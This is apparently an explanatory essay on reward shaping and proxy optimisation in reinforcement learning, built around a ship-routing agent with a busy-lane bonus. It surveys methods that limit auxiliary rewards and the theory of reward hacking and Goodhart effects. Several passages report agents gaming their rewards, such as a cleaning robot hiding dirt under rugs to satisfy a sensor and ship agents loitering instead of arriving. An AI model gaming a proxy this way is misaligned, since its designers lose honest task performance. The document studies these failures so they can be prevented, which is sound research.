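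In *How much can energy-efficient voyage planning save?*, Kisialiou and Halvorsen-Weare (2026) properly separated the effects of speed and routing, though their baseline was the shortest path at constant speed rather than real traffic. They simulated 48 weekly crossings from New Orleans to Rotterdam with fixed arrival times. Varying the speed along the shortest path saved about 7% of the energy. Also varying the route saved another 6.96%, for a total of 14.22%. The gain from routing was 2–5% in summer but often 10–20% in autumn and winter, reaching about 22% and 24% in two stormy weeks.

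Bora and colleagues' simulated voyages in the Gulf of Mexico follow a similar pattern, again with the shortest path as the baseline. Their agent cut emissions by 9.6% on average but by only 0.6% at the median. Most of the gain came from avoiding a few voyages with very high emissions. Emissions exceeded one and a half times the median on 4.8% of shortest-path voyages and on 0.5% of the agent's.

Following a default route therefore does little harm on an ordinary day but a lot on a bad one. The ship agent's bonus is calculated from a full year of traffic, so the bonus for a lane is the same in a calm week as in a storm. If captains left the lane during storms, the record includes their detours, but they are spread thinly over the cells the captains used, and nothing marks the weather as the reason.

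### When habit is the goal

Some designers want an agent to follow habit for its own sake. In *Preference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Historical Route Estimation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe that delivery drivers often change the shortest route their software suggests. A driver may want fewer traffic lights, a smoother road or a particular service station, and may find such preferences hard to express as a formula. The researchers therefore reward the agent for matching the driver's past routes.

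The reward combines route length with the *arc difference*, which measures how many links between consecutive stops differ from the driver's. With no weight on the arc difference, 31.3% of the agent's links differed from the historical ones. The figure fell to 26.7% at a weight of 0.1, 22.9% at 0.9 and 12.5% at 1. The results cover only similarity, so it isn't clear how much further the vehicles had to drive to achieve it.

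The "historical" routes were also simulated. For each set of 20 customers, Pan and colleagues multiplied every distance by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, used an algorithm to find a good route for the altered distances, and made 29 random variations of it. Each simulated driver treats some roads as up to 20% longer or shorter than they are. The agent is right to copy this behaviour if the alterations represent real preferences, such as a dislike of traffic lights, but if they represent misjudged distances, it is learning the driver's mistakes. The recorded routes would be identical in both cases, so the designer has to find out which is true some other way, perhaps by asking the drivers.

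### Routes that reinforce themselves

Once agents steer real ships, their voyages enter the traffic record, and the next version of the bonus rewards agents for taking the same routes. Biologists have studied a similar loop in ants, which lay a chemical called pheromone as they walk and tend to follow the strongest trail.

In *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the Argentine ant* (1990), Deneubourg, Aron and colleagues gave ants a bridge with two branches of equal length. The ants used both at first, but small chance differences grew until most of them took the same branch. The researchers modelled the chance that the next ant takes branch A as

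(k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

where A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, k is about 20 and n is about 2. If the first ten ants happen to take branch A, the eleventh follows with a probability of 69%. After a hundred, the probability is 97%, although the branches are equally good.

When one branch is longer, this loop can help ants settle on the shorter one. Ants on the short branch come back sooner, so its trail strengthens faster. Goss, Aron and colleagues found in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989) that colonies usually settled on the short branch. But when they opened it only after the ants had used the long one for 30 minutes, the colony stayed on the long one. The trail was good evidence of the better route only when both routes had been open from the start.

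The same problem occurs in ant algorithms, which search for short tours by having simulated ants add pheromone to the links of good ones. Sometimes every ant ends up repeating one mediocre tour. *MAX–MIN Ant System* (Stützle and Hoos, 2000) prevents this by keeping the pheromone on each link between two limits. The upper limit comes from evaporation. If each round removes a share ρ of the pheromone and adds an amount d, the level can't settle above d/ρ. The lower limit depends on how often the ants should repeat the best tour once the search has settled. If a tour takes 100 choices and an ant should reproduce the whole tour 5% of the time, it must follow the strongest trail with probability 0.05^(1/100), or about 97%, at each choice. The other links share the remaining 3%.

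A frequency bonus can amplify chance differences faster than ants do. Suppose that two branches of a shipping lane are equally good and captains split 51 to 49 between them. If the weight at the fork is each branch's share of traffic, the bonus is 0.003 higher on the busier branch. This breaks the tie, so an optimal agent takes that branch every time. If such agents steer half of the ships the following year, and captains choose as before, the branch carries 75.5% of the traffic and its advantage grows to 0.069. A KL penalty wouldn't have this effect, because an optimal agent would copy the 51-to-49 split when returns are equal.

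The agents' extra voyages are still evidence about hazards, since a rock would sink a ship whatever the reason for the voyage. They add no evidence about which branch suits ships better, because the agents chose their branch for the bonus. A designer who counts these voyages together with the captains' will overestimate how many people independently preferred that branch.

The ship agent's design has some of the safeguards of the MAX–MIN system. If the weight is a count, the cap of 0.5 acts as an upper limit. Rebuilding the graph from a single year of records would make old traffic fade, as pheromone evaporates. But the design has no lower limit. If the graph has edges only where ships sailed in the past year, an unused branch drops out of the next graph. The action mask then keeps every agent off that branch until a human captain uses it again.

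## Ways to keep an auxiliary term from taking over

A designer who adds a bonus for busy lanes may want it to speed up learning or settle close decisions, but not to send ships far out of their way. Several methods are meant to limit such a term, and each can be tested on the two-route example. The quiet route takes 100 steps and the busy one 120, with a penalty of 1 per step, a bonus of 0.5 per step on the busy route and no discounting unless stated otherwise. Without the bonus, the quiet route scores −100 and the busy route −120. With the bonus, the busy route scores −60, higher than the quiet route.

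### Weights, logarithms and caps

The simplest control is a weight w on the shaping term, so that the agent maximises R + wF. The busy route then scores −120 + 60w, which beats −100 when w is above 1/3. A weight of 0.3 keeps the ship on the quiet route here, but not on a chart where the busy route takes only 110 steps.

Designers usually find the weight of an auxiliary term by trial and error, and a good value for one task may be bad for the next. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried several weights for a curiosity bonus on a selection of Atari games. Making the bonus about as large as the game reward helped a lot in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge, and no single weight helped in every game.

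Taking the logarithm of the transit count limits how much larger the bonus can be on the busiest lanes than on the others. With log(1 + transits), a lane with 10,000 transits gives only about twice as much bonus per step as one with 100. But the choice between the two routes depends on how the bonus compares with the step penalty, rather than on how one lane compares with another.

A cap limits the bonus at each step, but the total can still grow with the length of the route. With a cap of 0.5 per step, the total can reach 60 on a 120-step route and 500 on a 1,000-step route.

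Vaidheeswaran and colleagues rescale the ship agent's whole reward to a reference voyage length, but this changes the bonus and the penalty by the same factor, so the busy route still earns more reward. Dividing only the bonus by the length of the voyage would have prevented this. On the 100-step voyage, the bonus would be 0.005 per step, or 0.6 over the busy route, which is too little to offset even one extra step.

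Their design doesn't rescale the penalty of 1,900 for an invalid move, so on a voyage of twice the reference length the penalty is twice as large relative to the other rewards. This matters only for agents without the action mask, since the others can't make invalid moves.

### A limit on the total bonus

The designer can instead limit the total bonus in an episode. The program still adds 0.5 for each busy step, but stops once the total reaches a limit B. With B = 10, the busy route scores −110 and the ship takes the quiet one.

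As proved earlier, the loss in task return can't exceed the extra shaping reward that the new policy collects. If all bonuses are positive and this limit keeps their sum from exceeding B, the loss can't exceed B either. With a penalty of 1 per step, a total limit of 10 allows fewer than 10 extra steps, whether the voyage takes 100 steps or 500, and a total limit below 1 means the bonus can only break ties. Under the per-step cap of 0.5, a 500-step voyage could grow by up to 499 steps.

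The budget makes the reward depend on how much bonus the agent has already collected, so the agent has to observe the remaining budget. Otherwise, the same move from the same cell sometimes earns 0.5 and sometimes nothing, for no reason the agent can detect. The ship agent would need an extra input for the remaining budget.

A budget of 10 also runs out after 20 busy steps. After that, the bonus no longer favours busy water, and a route with 20 busy steps receives the same total bonus as one with 100. The designer could avoid this by giving a bonus on arrival equal to B times the share of the voyage spent in busy water, so that a route half in busy water receives 5. The limit on the loss stays the same, but a bonus given only at the end does little to guide a new agent.

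### Fading the term out

If the bonus is only there to guide learning, the designer can choose a starting weight and a schedule for reducing it to zero during training. After that, the agent trains on the task reward alone.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that once the bonus has finished decaying, any fixed policy has the same return with shaping as without it. This result concerns the reward, and the paper points out that it doesn't undo any changes the bonus made to the agent earlier in training.

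In the two-route example, a bonus that falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 drops below the break-even value of 0.167 two-thirds of the way through training. Until then, the busy route has the higher return, so the agent has only the last third of training to learn to prefer the other route. By that point, the ship agent's learning rate would have fallen to about a third of its starting value. An agent with that schedule might well still take the busy route at the end of training, even though the bonus has fallen to zero.

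*PhysEDA* (2026), a learning framework for designing electronic circuits, lowers the shaping term's weight along a cosine curve instead of a straight line. The weight is still 85% of its starting value after a quarter of training, then falls to zero by the end. The paper keeps the weight high early on so that the agent quickly finds reasonable layouts. In the shipping example, the weight would reach the break-even value after 61% of training, slightly earlier than with the straight line.

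A potential-based term with a fixed weight leaves the best policy unchanged, but a strong one can still dominate what an agent learns in limited time, so *PhysEDA* fades it out. Bahrpeyma explains that a changing weight w also leaves the best policy unchanged if the added reward is γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight at the next step. *PhysEDA* multiplies both potentials by the same weight, so the added rewards don't cancel exactly, though the difference is small when the weight changes slowly.

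#### PIES

With a fading bonus, the agent's estimates of future reward contain old payments that it later has to unlearn. PIES, the method that Behboudian and colleagues proposed for arbitrary advice, mostly avoids this by keeping the advice out of those estimates. The agent learns Q(s, a) from the task reward. Separately, it learns A(s, a), the total advice reward it can expect after taking action a. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest value of

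Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. The designer sets C, the number of episodes for which the advice influences the agent.

Suppose the agent has learned both routes. At the fork, Q is −100 for the quiet route and −120 for the busy one, and A is 60 for the busy one. The agent takes the busy route while ξ is above 1/3. With C = 300, it switches after 200 episodes, and it needs no further learning to do so because its Q-values already rank the quiet route higher. If it has rarely tried the quiet route, however, its Q-values for that route may be wrong, and it needs to explore more after the advice has gone.

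Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On the grid, the advice rewarded moves right or down, towards the goal. On cart-pole, it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. PIES learned faster on both tasks than an agent without advice, averaged over 50 runs on the grid and 30 on cart-pole. It also found the shortest route on the two-by-two grid, where the advice was misleading.

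The researchers chose C separately for each test from a few values. On the two-by-two grid, the best C was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good doesn't know which C to use. The final policy should be the same with either value if training lasts long enough, but bad advice with a large C wastes many episodes.

#### Fixed schedules and the reverse order

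A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to the agent's progress. Chen and colleagues found that fading out a curiosity bonus worked better than keeping it constant across 61 Atari games. In the game Carnival, though, their adaptive method gave the bonus more influence late in training, which a schedule that only reduces the bonus could not do, and scores jumped at the same time.

For a term that expresses a preference, the opposite order makes more sense. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper, trains on a base reward and then adds the remaining terms, either at once or gradually. It warns that a sudden switch could shift the agent's Q-values enough to make its policy unstable, but suggests that a fairly quick change may be safe because the base reward remains part of the full reward. This order gives the agent time to learn the task without interference, but it doesn't limit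 the final trade-off, and the busy route still scores highest once the full bonus of 0.5 is in place.

### Holding task performance to a target

A constraint lets the agent collect the bonus only while it performs well enough on the task. The designer sets a minimum task return, and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training to meet it.

Write J_R(π) for the task return of the agent's policy π, and J_R(π_ref) for that of a second policy used as the standard. The agent trains on the reward

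(1 + α)R + F

where α is a multiplier that the algorithm updates as training proceeds:

α ← α − η[J_R(π) − J_R(π_ref)], but never below 0

Here η is a small step size. If the agent does worse on the task than the reference, the bracket is negative, so α rises and the task reward counts for more. If the agent does better, α falls and the shaping term counts for more.

#### EIPO

The reference policy in Chen and colleagues' method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), is trained on the task reward alone. If that policy is optimal, an agent that meets the constraint is also optimal for the task.

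In the two-route example, suppose the task-only policy has found the quiet route, while the agent begins on the busy one with α = 0. The bracket is −20, so with η = 0.01 each update raises α by 0.2. After ten updates α is 2, and both routes score −300. The next update makes the quiet route score higher, so the agent switches to it. The bracket is then zero and α stops rising. The designer does not have to calculate the break-even bonus, because the algorithm finds the required weight from the difference in task return.

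The method depends on the task-only policy being good. If that policy never finds port and runs out of time after 500 steps, its task return is −500. The busy route easily meets this standard, so α stays at 0 and the agent keeps following it. This could well happen to the ship agent, which made little progress without its positive rewards. The designer could avoid this by treating the progress term as part of the task.

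EIPO worked as intended on a small map. The goal at the top gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there, while objects in a corridor at the bottom change position each episode, so they always look new. An agent with a plain curiosity bonus explored the corridor and did worse than one without the bonus. EIPO did better than both, averaged over five runs. Its multiplier fell early in training, which favoured exploration, and rose after the agent found the goal.

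Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability that a run with one method outscores a run with another on the same game. This probability was 0.49 for the plain curiosity bonus against training on game points alone, so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. For EIPO, it was 0.65 against training on game points alone (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67) and 0.59 against a bonus that faded out on a fixed schedule.

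Another baseline also trained two policies and used a KL penalty to keep them similar, but did not constrain task return. When both were compared with task-only training, it did no better than a curiosity bonus with normalised game rewards, which suggests that the constraint accounts for much of EIPO's gain. That gain was less consistent when EIPO used another kind of curiosity bonus. The starting α and the step size may need tuning for each bonus, so EIPO replaces one weight with two settings. Performance seems less sensitive to these settings than to the weight, at least with the bonus Chen and colleagues mainly used.

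Designers who would accept a few extra steps for the sake of busy lanes might lower the standard by 10, to −110. This does not limit every detour to 10 steps, because the constraint applies to the average return. The policy that collects the most total reward under this constraint takes the 120-step route on half its voyages and the quiet route on the rest.

#### HEPO

In robotics, agents often learn very little from the task reward alone, so a policy trained only on that reward is a weak standard. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) therefore uses a policy trained only on the shaping reward, or "heuristic", as the reference. Its method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO), trains this reference policy alongside the main one. Each policy collects half of the data and learns from all of it.

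HEPO was tested on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. It had a 62% probability of outperforming training on the heuristic alone, which is the standard approach for these tasks. The benchmark designers had put a lot of work into the heuristics. A fixed mixture of task and heuristic rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone. EIPO did better than training on the task reward, but not better than the heuristic.

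Lee and colleagues found that potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, and concluded that its guarantee "rarely holds in practice". But the guarantee doesn't cover how much an agent learns in limited time. They also used the heuristic reward as the potential, and a good reward for a single step isn't necessarily a good estimate of how promising a state is.

A second experiment used less careful heuristics. Twelve graduate students each wrote a reward function for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Half of them refined their function with HEPO and half with PPO. Two of the functions had a sign error and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve functions. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO on the heuristic alone scored 0.44, where 1 is the result with the benchmark's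 own heuristic. HEPO did significantly better with nine of the twelve functions.

These are good results, but HEPO's constraint wouldn't help in the two-route example. A policy trained only on the busy-lane bonus would circle in the lanes until the 500-step limit, for a task return of −500. The busy route returns −120, which is already better, so α falls to zero and the agent keeps the detour. If the heuristic also includes the step penalty, its policy takes the busy route. An agent on that route then meets the constraint exactly, so the constraint doesn't push it to do better. HEPO keeps an agent from ending up worse than its heuristic policy, but Lee and colleagues say that it isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy for the task.

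### A known gap in a cleaning task

A designer can penalize specific ways of earning the proxy without doing the task, instead of measuring task return. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small environment where the exact gap between the proxy and task return is known.

A robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and this count is the proxy. The true reward is 1 for each piece of dirt that reaches the bin. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt got the highest possible sensor reading of 24 and delivered nothing. A policy that took dirt to the bin got almost the same reading, 23.9, and delivered 3.6 pieces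 on average.

Osei trained one agent on changes in the sensor reading, with a potential-based term to help it find dirt. A second agent also lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if the episode ended while it was carrying an undelivered piece.

| Final policy | Sensor reading | Pieces delivered (of 4) | Pieces covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With the penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

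The penalty works because of an identity. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed in the robot's possession. The rise in the sensor reading over an episode therefore equals the deliveries plus the number of penalised events. If the designer charges λ for each event, the total becomes

deliveries + (1 − λ) × penalised events

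At λ = 1, the penalized reward equals the true reward. At λ = 2, the robot loses a net 1 point for covering a piece of dirt. The agent never receives the true reward directly, but the penalty reconstructs it from information that the sensor doesn't have. The method therefore needs a complete list of the ways to cheat and a means of detecting each one.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the identity because both agents used a single layout and the penalty was not the only difference between them. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. An earlier version, in which the demonstrations gradually dropped out of the agent's memory, slid back towards delivering nothing, so the penalty alone was evidently not enough for this agent to learn to deliver.

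The final policy still showed some of the behaviour that the penalty targets. By Osei's accounts it had one penalised event, and since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode with a piece of dirt on board. The figures for the first agent are slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with a reading of 20, so a reading of 23 means three pieces had disappeared, but the accounts list only two.

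Osei also derives a stronger version but doesn't test it. If the program allows at most K penalised events per episode, the rise in the sensor reading can exceed the number of deliveries by at most K. This limit holds in every episode, whereas a multiplier only discourages cheating on average.

The designer of the ship agent could impose a similar hard limit on detours. With a limit of K extra steps on a voyage of 100 steps, the action mask would permit a move only if the steps taken so far, plus the move, plus the shortest remaining distance, came to at most 100 + K. With K = 10, the ship could not take the 120-step route, but it could still use busy lanes on any route of up to 110 steps. The agent's program already has an action mask and computes the shortest distances for the progress term, but the agent would also have to observe how many steps it had taken. The limit covers only distance,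 so the ship could still choose a route with worse wind or higher fuel use.

### Strict priority for the task

A designer who wants the bonus only to break ties can rank the two rewards instead of adding them. This is called *lexicographic* reinforcement learning because a dictionary orders words the same way, by their first letter and then by the second only when the first letters match.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns separate Q-values for each reward. In every state, the agent keeps the actions whose task value is within a tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest bonus value. At the fork in the two-route example, the task value is −100 for the quiet route and −120 for the busy one. With τ = 0.5, the agent discards the busy route, however large the bonus is. If a third route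 also took 100 steps and had some busy cells, the agent would prefer it to the quiet one. The designer doesn't need to set a weight, and the same rule works on voyages of any length.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the method finds a policy that is best for the bonus among the policies that are best for the task. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, enough visits to all of them, and a tolerance τ smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state. The designer generally can't know that difference in advance. For larger tolerances, the loss in task return is at most τ/(1 − γ), because the agent gives up at most τ at each decision.

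With discounting, a tolerance that looks small can be too large. If the task reward is −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a sideways move n cells from port lowers the return by 0.99ⁿ, because it only postpones the end of the penalties. At 100 cells this is about 0.37. A tolerance of 0.5 allows a sideways move at every step while the ship is at least 69 cells out, so the ship could sail back and forth among busy cells forever. Starting 100 cells out, it would lose about 37 in task return, which is within the theoretical limit of 50.

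The same paper has a version for PPO and similar algorithms. It again uses a multiplier λ on the task reward:

λ ← λ + η[k − τ − J_R(π)], but never below 0

Here k is the task return the agent reached by training on the task. The agent learns the bonus more slowly, and λ rises whenever the bonus pushes task return more than τ below k. Unlike EIPO, this method needs no second policy, because it compares the agent's task return with the agent's own earlier result.

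Strict priority can make the lower-ranked reward irrelevant. Skalse and colleagues tested several algorithms on a grid where an agent should reach a goal and avoid unsafe squares, and where a random push moved it one time in ten. They ranked safety first. The version that learns Q-values was the safest, but it earned no reward for reaching the goal. If a ship's task reward ranks above the bonus and includes fuel measured to several decimal places, two routes will almost never tie exactly. The bonus would then have no effect unless the designer sets a tolerance, which again requires deciding how much loss of task reward to accept.

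The ranking also gives little protection while the agent is bad at the task. In a simulated traffic junction where avoiding collisions came first, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random agent, but the lexicographic algorithms still improved at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. Similarly, a ship that hadn't learned to reach port would collect the bonus in busy lanes instead.

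An older approach, thresholding, treats the first objective as satisfied once it reaches a set level. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report that earlier thresholding methods had no guarantees because the Bellman equation, the usual rule for calculating a state's value from the states that follow it, doesn't apply to them. Some of these agents failed to reach the goal.

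### Weights learned in an outer loop

In the last method, a second learning process sets the weights. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the agent trains on R + z(s, a)F, where the weight z can differ for every state and action. An outer loop estimates how a small change in the weights would change the agent's policy, and therefore the task return, then adjusts the weights to raise that return. The designer supplies the shaping term F and the two learning rates.

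Hu and colleagues tested this on cart-pole, where an episode lasts at most 200 steps, with 20 runs per method. With a helpful shaping term, the average weights rose from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8 in two versions of the method. They then reversed the term, so that it punished the agent for straightening the pole. Agents that added this term directly to the reward did badly throughout. In the variant with continuous actions, agents with learned weights kept the pole up for about 130 to 180 steps. The outer loop had made the weights negative, which turned the harmful term into a helpful one.

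A single learned weight did even better in both of these tests, because in each one the term either helped everywhere or hurt everywhere. Separate weights did better when the term helped if the pole leaned right and hurt if it leaned left. A bonus for busy lanes probably resembles this mixed case, since some lanes are busy for good reasons and others because people use them out of habit.

In another experiment, five simulated robots had to move, but the shaping term conflicted with this task by rewarding them for using little force. With a one-legged hopping robot, two versions of the method first reduced the force, then increased it again, and ended far ahead of the other methods.

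In the two-route example, the outer loop must lower the bonus weight below 1/3. The task return is −120 at any weight above 1/3 and −100 at any weight below it, so if the agent always takes the best route for its reward, a small change in the weight has no effect. The outer loop gets a useful signal only while the agent still varies its choices. Once the agent is on the quiet route, all weights below 1/3, even negative ones, are equally good for the task, so the bonus may stop breaking ties in favour of busy lanes. The method is therefore a poor fit for a designer who wants that preference.

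Hu and colleagues have no proof that the final policy is the best one for the task. The same trade-off appears across the additive shaping methods that Bahrpeyma classifies in a survey. None of them both chooses the shaping term by measured task return and guarantees that the best policy stays the same, although Bahrpeyma doesn't consider the combination impossible.

### What the designer has to know

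| Method | What the designer needs to know in advance | Route in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or cap per step | The lengths of the competing routes | Busy, unless the bonus is below 0.167 |
| Limit on the total bonus | The largest acceptable loss in task return | Quiet, if the limit is below 20 |
| Decay to zero, including PIES | How long the agent needs the guidance | Quiet, if enough training remains afterwards |
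| EIPO | That an agent can learn the task without the bonus | Quiet, if the task-only policy finds it |
| HEPO | That the shaping reward alone produces good task performance | Busy |
| Penalty for known faults | Every way to earn the proxy without doing the task, and how to detect it | Quiet, if each extra step costs more than 2 on top of the usual penalty |
| Hard limit on extra steps | The shortest distance to port from every cell | Quiet, if the limit is below 20 |
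| Strict priority | The smallest difference in task value that matters | Quiet, if the tolerance is below 20 |
| Weights learned in an outer loop | A task reward that the agent earns often enough to compare weights | Quiet, if the agent keeps trying both routes |

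## What happens when a proxy is optimised harder

In August 2026, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues reported that more training made agents worse at reaching their destination in a study of Arctic shipping. The study drew on 3,186 voyages that 202 cargo ships and tankers made between 2016 and 2024. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain the ships' recorded behaviour, then trained new agents on that reward. With the simplest learned reward, the share of the agents' voyages that reached their destination rose to 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as training went on.

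### Three tests of a learned reward

The simplest reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Five describe wind, waves and ice, six describe the ship's position and where its destination lies, and nine describe the ship itself. None of them counts past visits, so this reward contains no bonus for busy lanes. Past traffic affects the reward only through the weights, which the researchers adjusted until simulated ships spent their time in roughly the same conditions as real ones. The reward is therefore a proxy for a good voyage, based on the conditions that real ships were usually in.

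The researchers also trained two rewards that replace the weighted sum with a neural network. One of these includes an estimate of each ship's individual preferences. They tested all three rewards in three ways:

- **Prediction.** How much probability does the model give to the moves that ships outside the training data really made?
- **Route decoding.** If a program works out a whole route from the reward, how close is it to the real one?
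- **Transfer.** If the reward is frozen and a new agent trains on it for 12,800 voyages, how often does the agent arrive within 512 steps?

| Reward | Typical probability of the real move | Decoded routes | New agents' arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17% | 0.77 times the real length | 38.5% at best, then 17.5% |
| Neural network | 23% | 12–14 times the real length | 59.1% |
| Neural network with ship preferences | 20% | 12–14 times the real length | 59.2% |
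| None (random valid moves) | 15% | – | 8.9% |

The linear reward was the worst at predicting moves but gave the most realistic routes. At their furthest point, its routes were typically about 46 kilometres from the real ones. A prediction test covers only situations that real ships were in, but in a decoded route one bad move can put the ship somewhere the records don't cover, where the next move may be worse.

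Even the realistic routes, which followed the right corridor, never ended at the destination. The new agents also loitered in high-reward water. This earned them more than arriving, because a ship in this model can stay in its cell and stops collecting reward when it arrives.

Whether loitering increases a ship's total reward depends on the overall level of the reward, since a constant bonus per step favours staying at sea. The nine ship features are constant during a voyage, but they can still affect the linear model's choices because a ship stops collecting the amount they add when it arrives. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that the features can't affect those choices because they raise the value of every option equally, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Without the ship features, the linear model's typical probability for the real move fell from 17% to 15%, no better than chance.

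The contrast between the rewards needs some caution, because each kind did best on the test that resembled its own training. The researchers fitted the linear reward with the same kind of calculation that decoded the routes. They fitted the neural networks alongside an agent trained with PPO, the algorithm used in the transfer test. The best transfer result, 80.9%, came from a network with two parts, one that scores states and one in the form of potential-based shaping. The new agents trained on the state scores alone, and in theory leaving out the shaping part does not change which policies are best.

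### Hackable rewards

In the Arctic study, loitering scored higher than arriving under the learned reward, although arriving was the point of the voyage. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a general definition on disagreements of this kind. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

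where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The definition doesn't require that training would ever make this switch.

Their main theorem is that, for an agent that can vary its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but almost any other added term fails it. The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies close to the best under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies.

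The proof uses *visit counts*, the expected number of times that a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by the matching reward. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward defines a direction in which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A policy that gives every action some probability can be changed in any direction that the environment allows, including this one.

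Even a bonus that only breaks ties is hackable in this sense. Suppose two routes take 100 steps, one busy and one quiet, and a third, also quiet, takes 120. Each step gives a reward of −1, and each busy step adds a bonus of 0.005.

| Policy | Task return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quiet 100-step route | −100 | −100 |
| Always the busy 100-step route | −100 | −99.5 |
| Busy 100-step route on 98% of voyages, 120-step route on 2% | −100.4 | −99.9 |

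With the bonus, the policy in the last row scores higher than the one in the first row, although it is worse for the task. But an agent that maximises the return with the bonus always takes the busy 100-step route and loses nothing. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a hackable pair of rewards is far from certain to be hacked. A pair can also be hackable only because of some elaborate behaviour that has a low proxy return and a high true return, and that an agent is unlikely to discover in training.

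A designer has more freedom when the list of policies is finite. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no combination scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the two rooms are worth more.

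They also proved that a finite list of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but the proof needed a correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A list of two unequal routes shows why. Any reward ranks the two routes correctly, reverses them or makes them equal, so a useful proxy must be either hackable or equivalent to the true reward.

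### Why performance rises before it falls

Hackability doesn't explain why the Arctic agents got better before they got worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation that starts from the same visit counts.

The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. Training tends to move a policy in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the solid, this is the direction of the proxy reward itself, so the true return also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy return, and this may lower the true return.

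A ship with three routes can follow such a path. The quiet route takes 100 steps, the busy one takes 120, and a third, also through quiet water, takes 150. Each step costs 1, and each busy step earns a bonus of 0.5. The ship first chooses among the routes at random, then shifts its probabilities in the direction that raises the total reward fastest.

| Stage | Quiet | Busy | Wandering | Total reward | Task return |
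|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | −103.3 | −123.3 |
| Wandering route abandoned | 36% | 64% | 0% | −74.3 | −112.9 |
| End of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | −60 | −120 |

At first, most of the gain in total reward comes from giving up the wandering route, which is bad under both rewards. Once that route's probability reaches zero, the ship can gain more only by moving from the quiet route to the busy one, which lowers the task return. The total reward rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that number would miss the fall in task return.

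To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grids, trees and random environments, with pairs of random rewards at various angles to each other. They controlled the optimisation pressure by changing how strongly the method favoured randomness. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. This figure counts drops of any size, and designers don't choose proxies at random, so it shows that the effect isn't unusual but doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice. Drops were less likely when the angle between the rewards was small.

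The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. After each stretch of training, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance that the visit counts moved. Training stops when this ratio falls below

sin θ × the size of the proxy reward

where θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The size is measured after removing any part of the reward that no policy can affect. A slow gain means that the policy is sliding along a face at a steep angle to the proxy, where some true reward within the allowed angle could be falling.

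In the three-route example, with the route probabilities as coordinates, the angle is about 50 degrees and sin θ is 0.76. The total reward rises by 63.8 per unit of distance before the ship abandons the wandering route and by 28.3 afterwards, which is 44% as much. This is below the 76% threshold, so the rule stops training at the right moment. A designer who wrongly assumed the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 34%, continue training, and lose 7.1 in task return.

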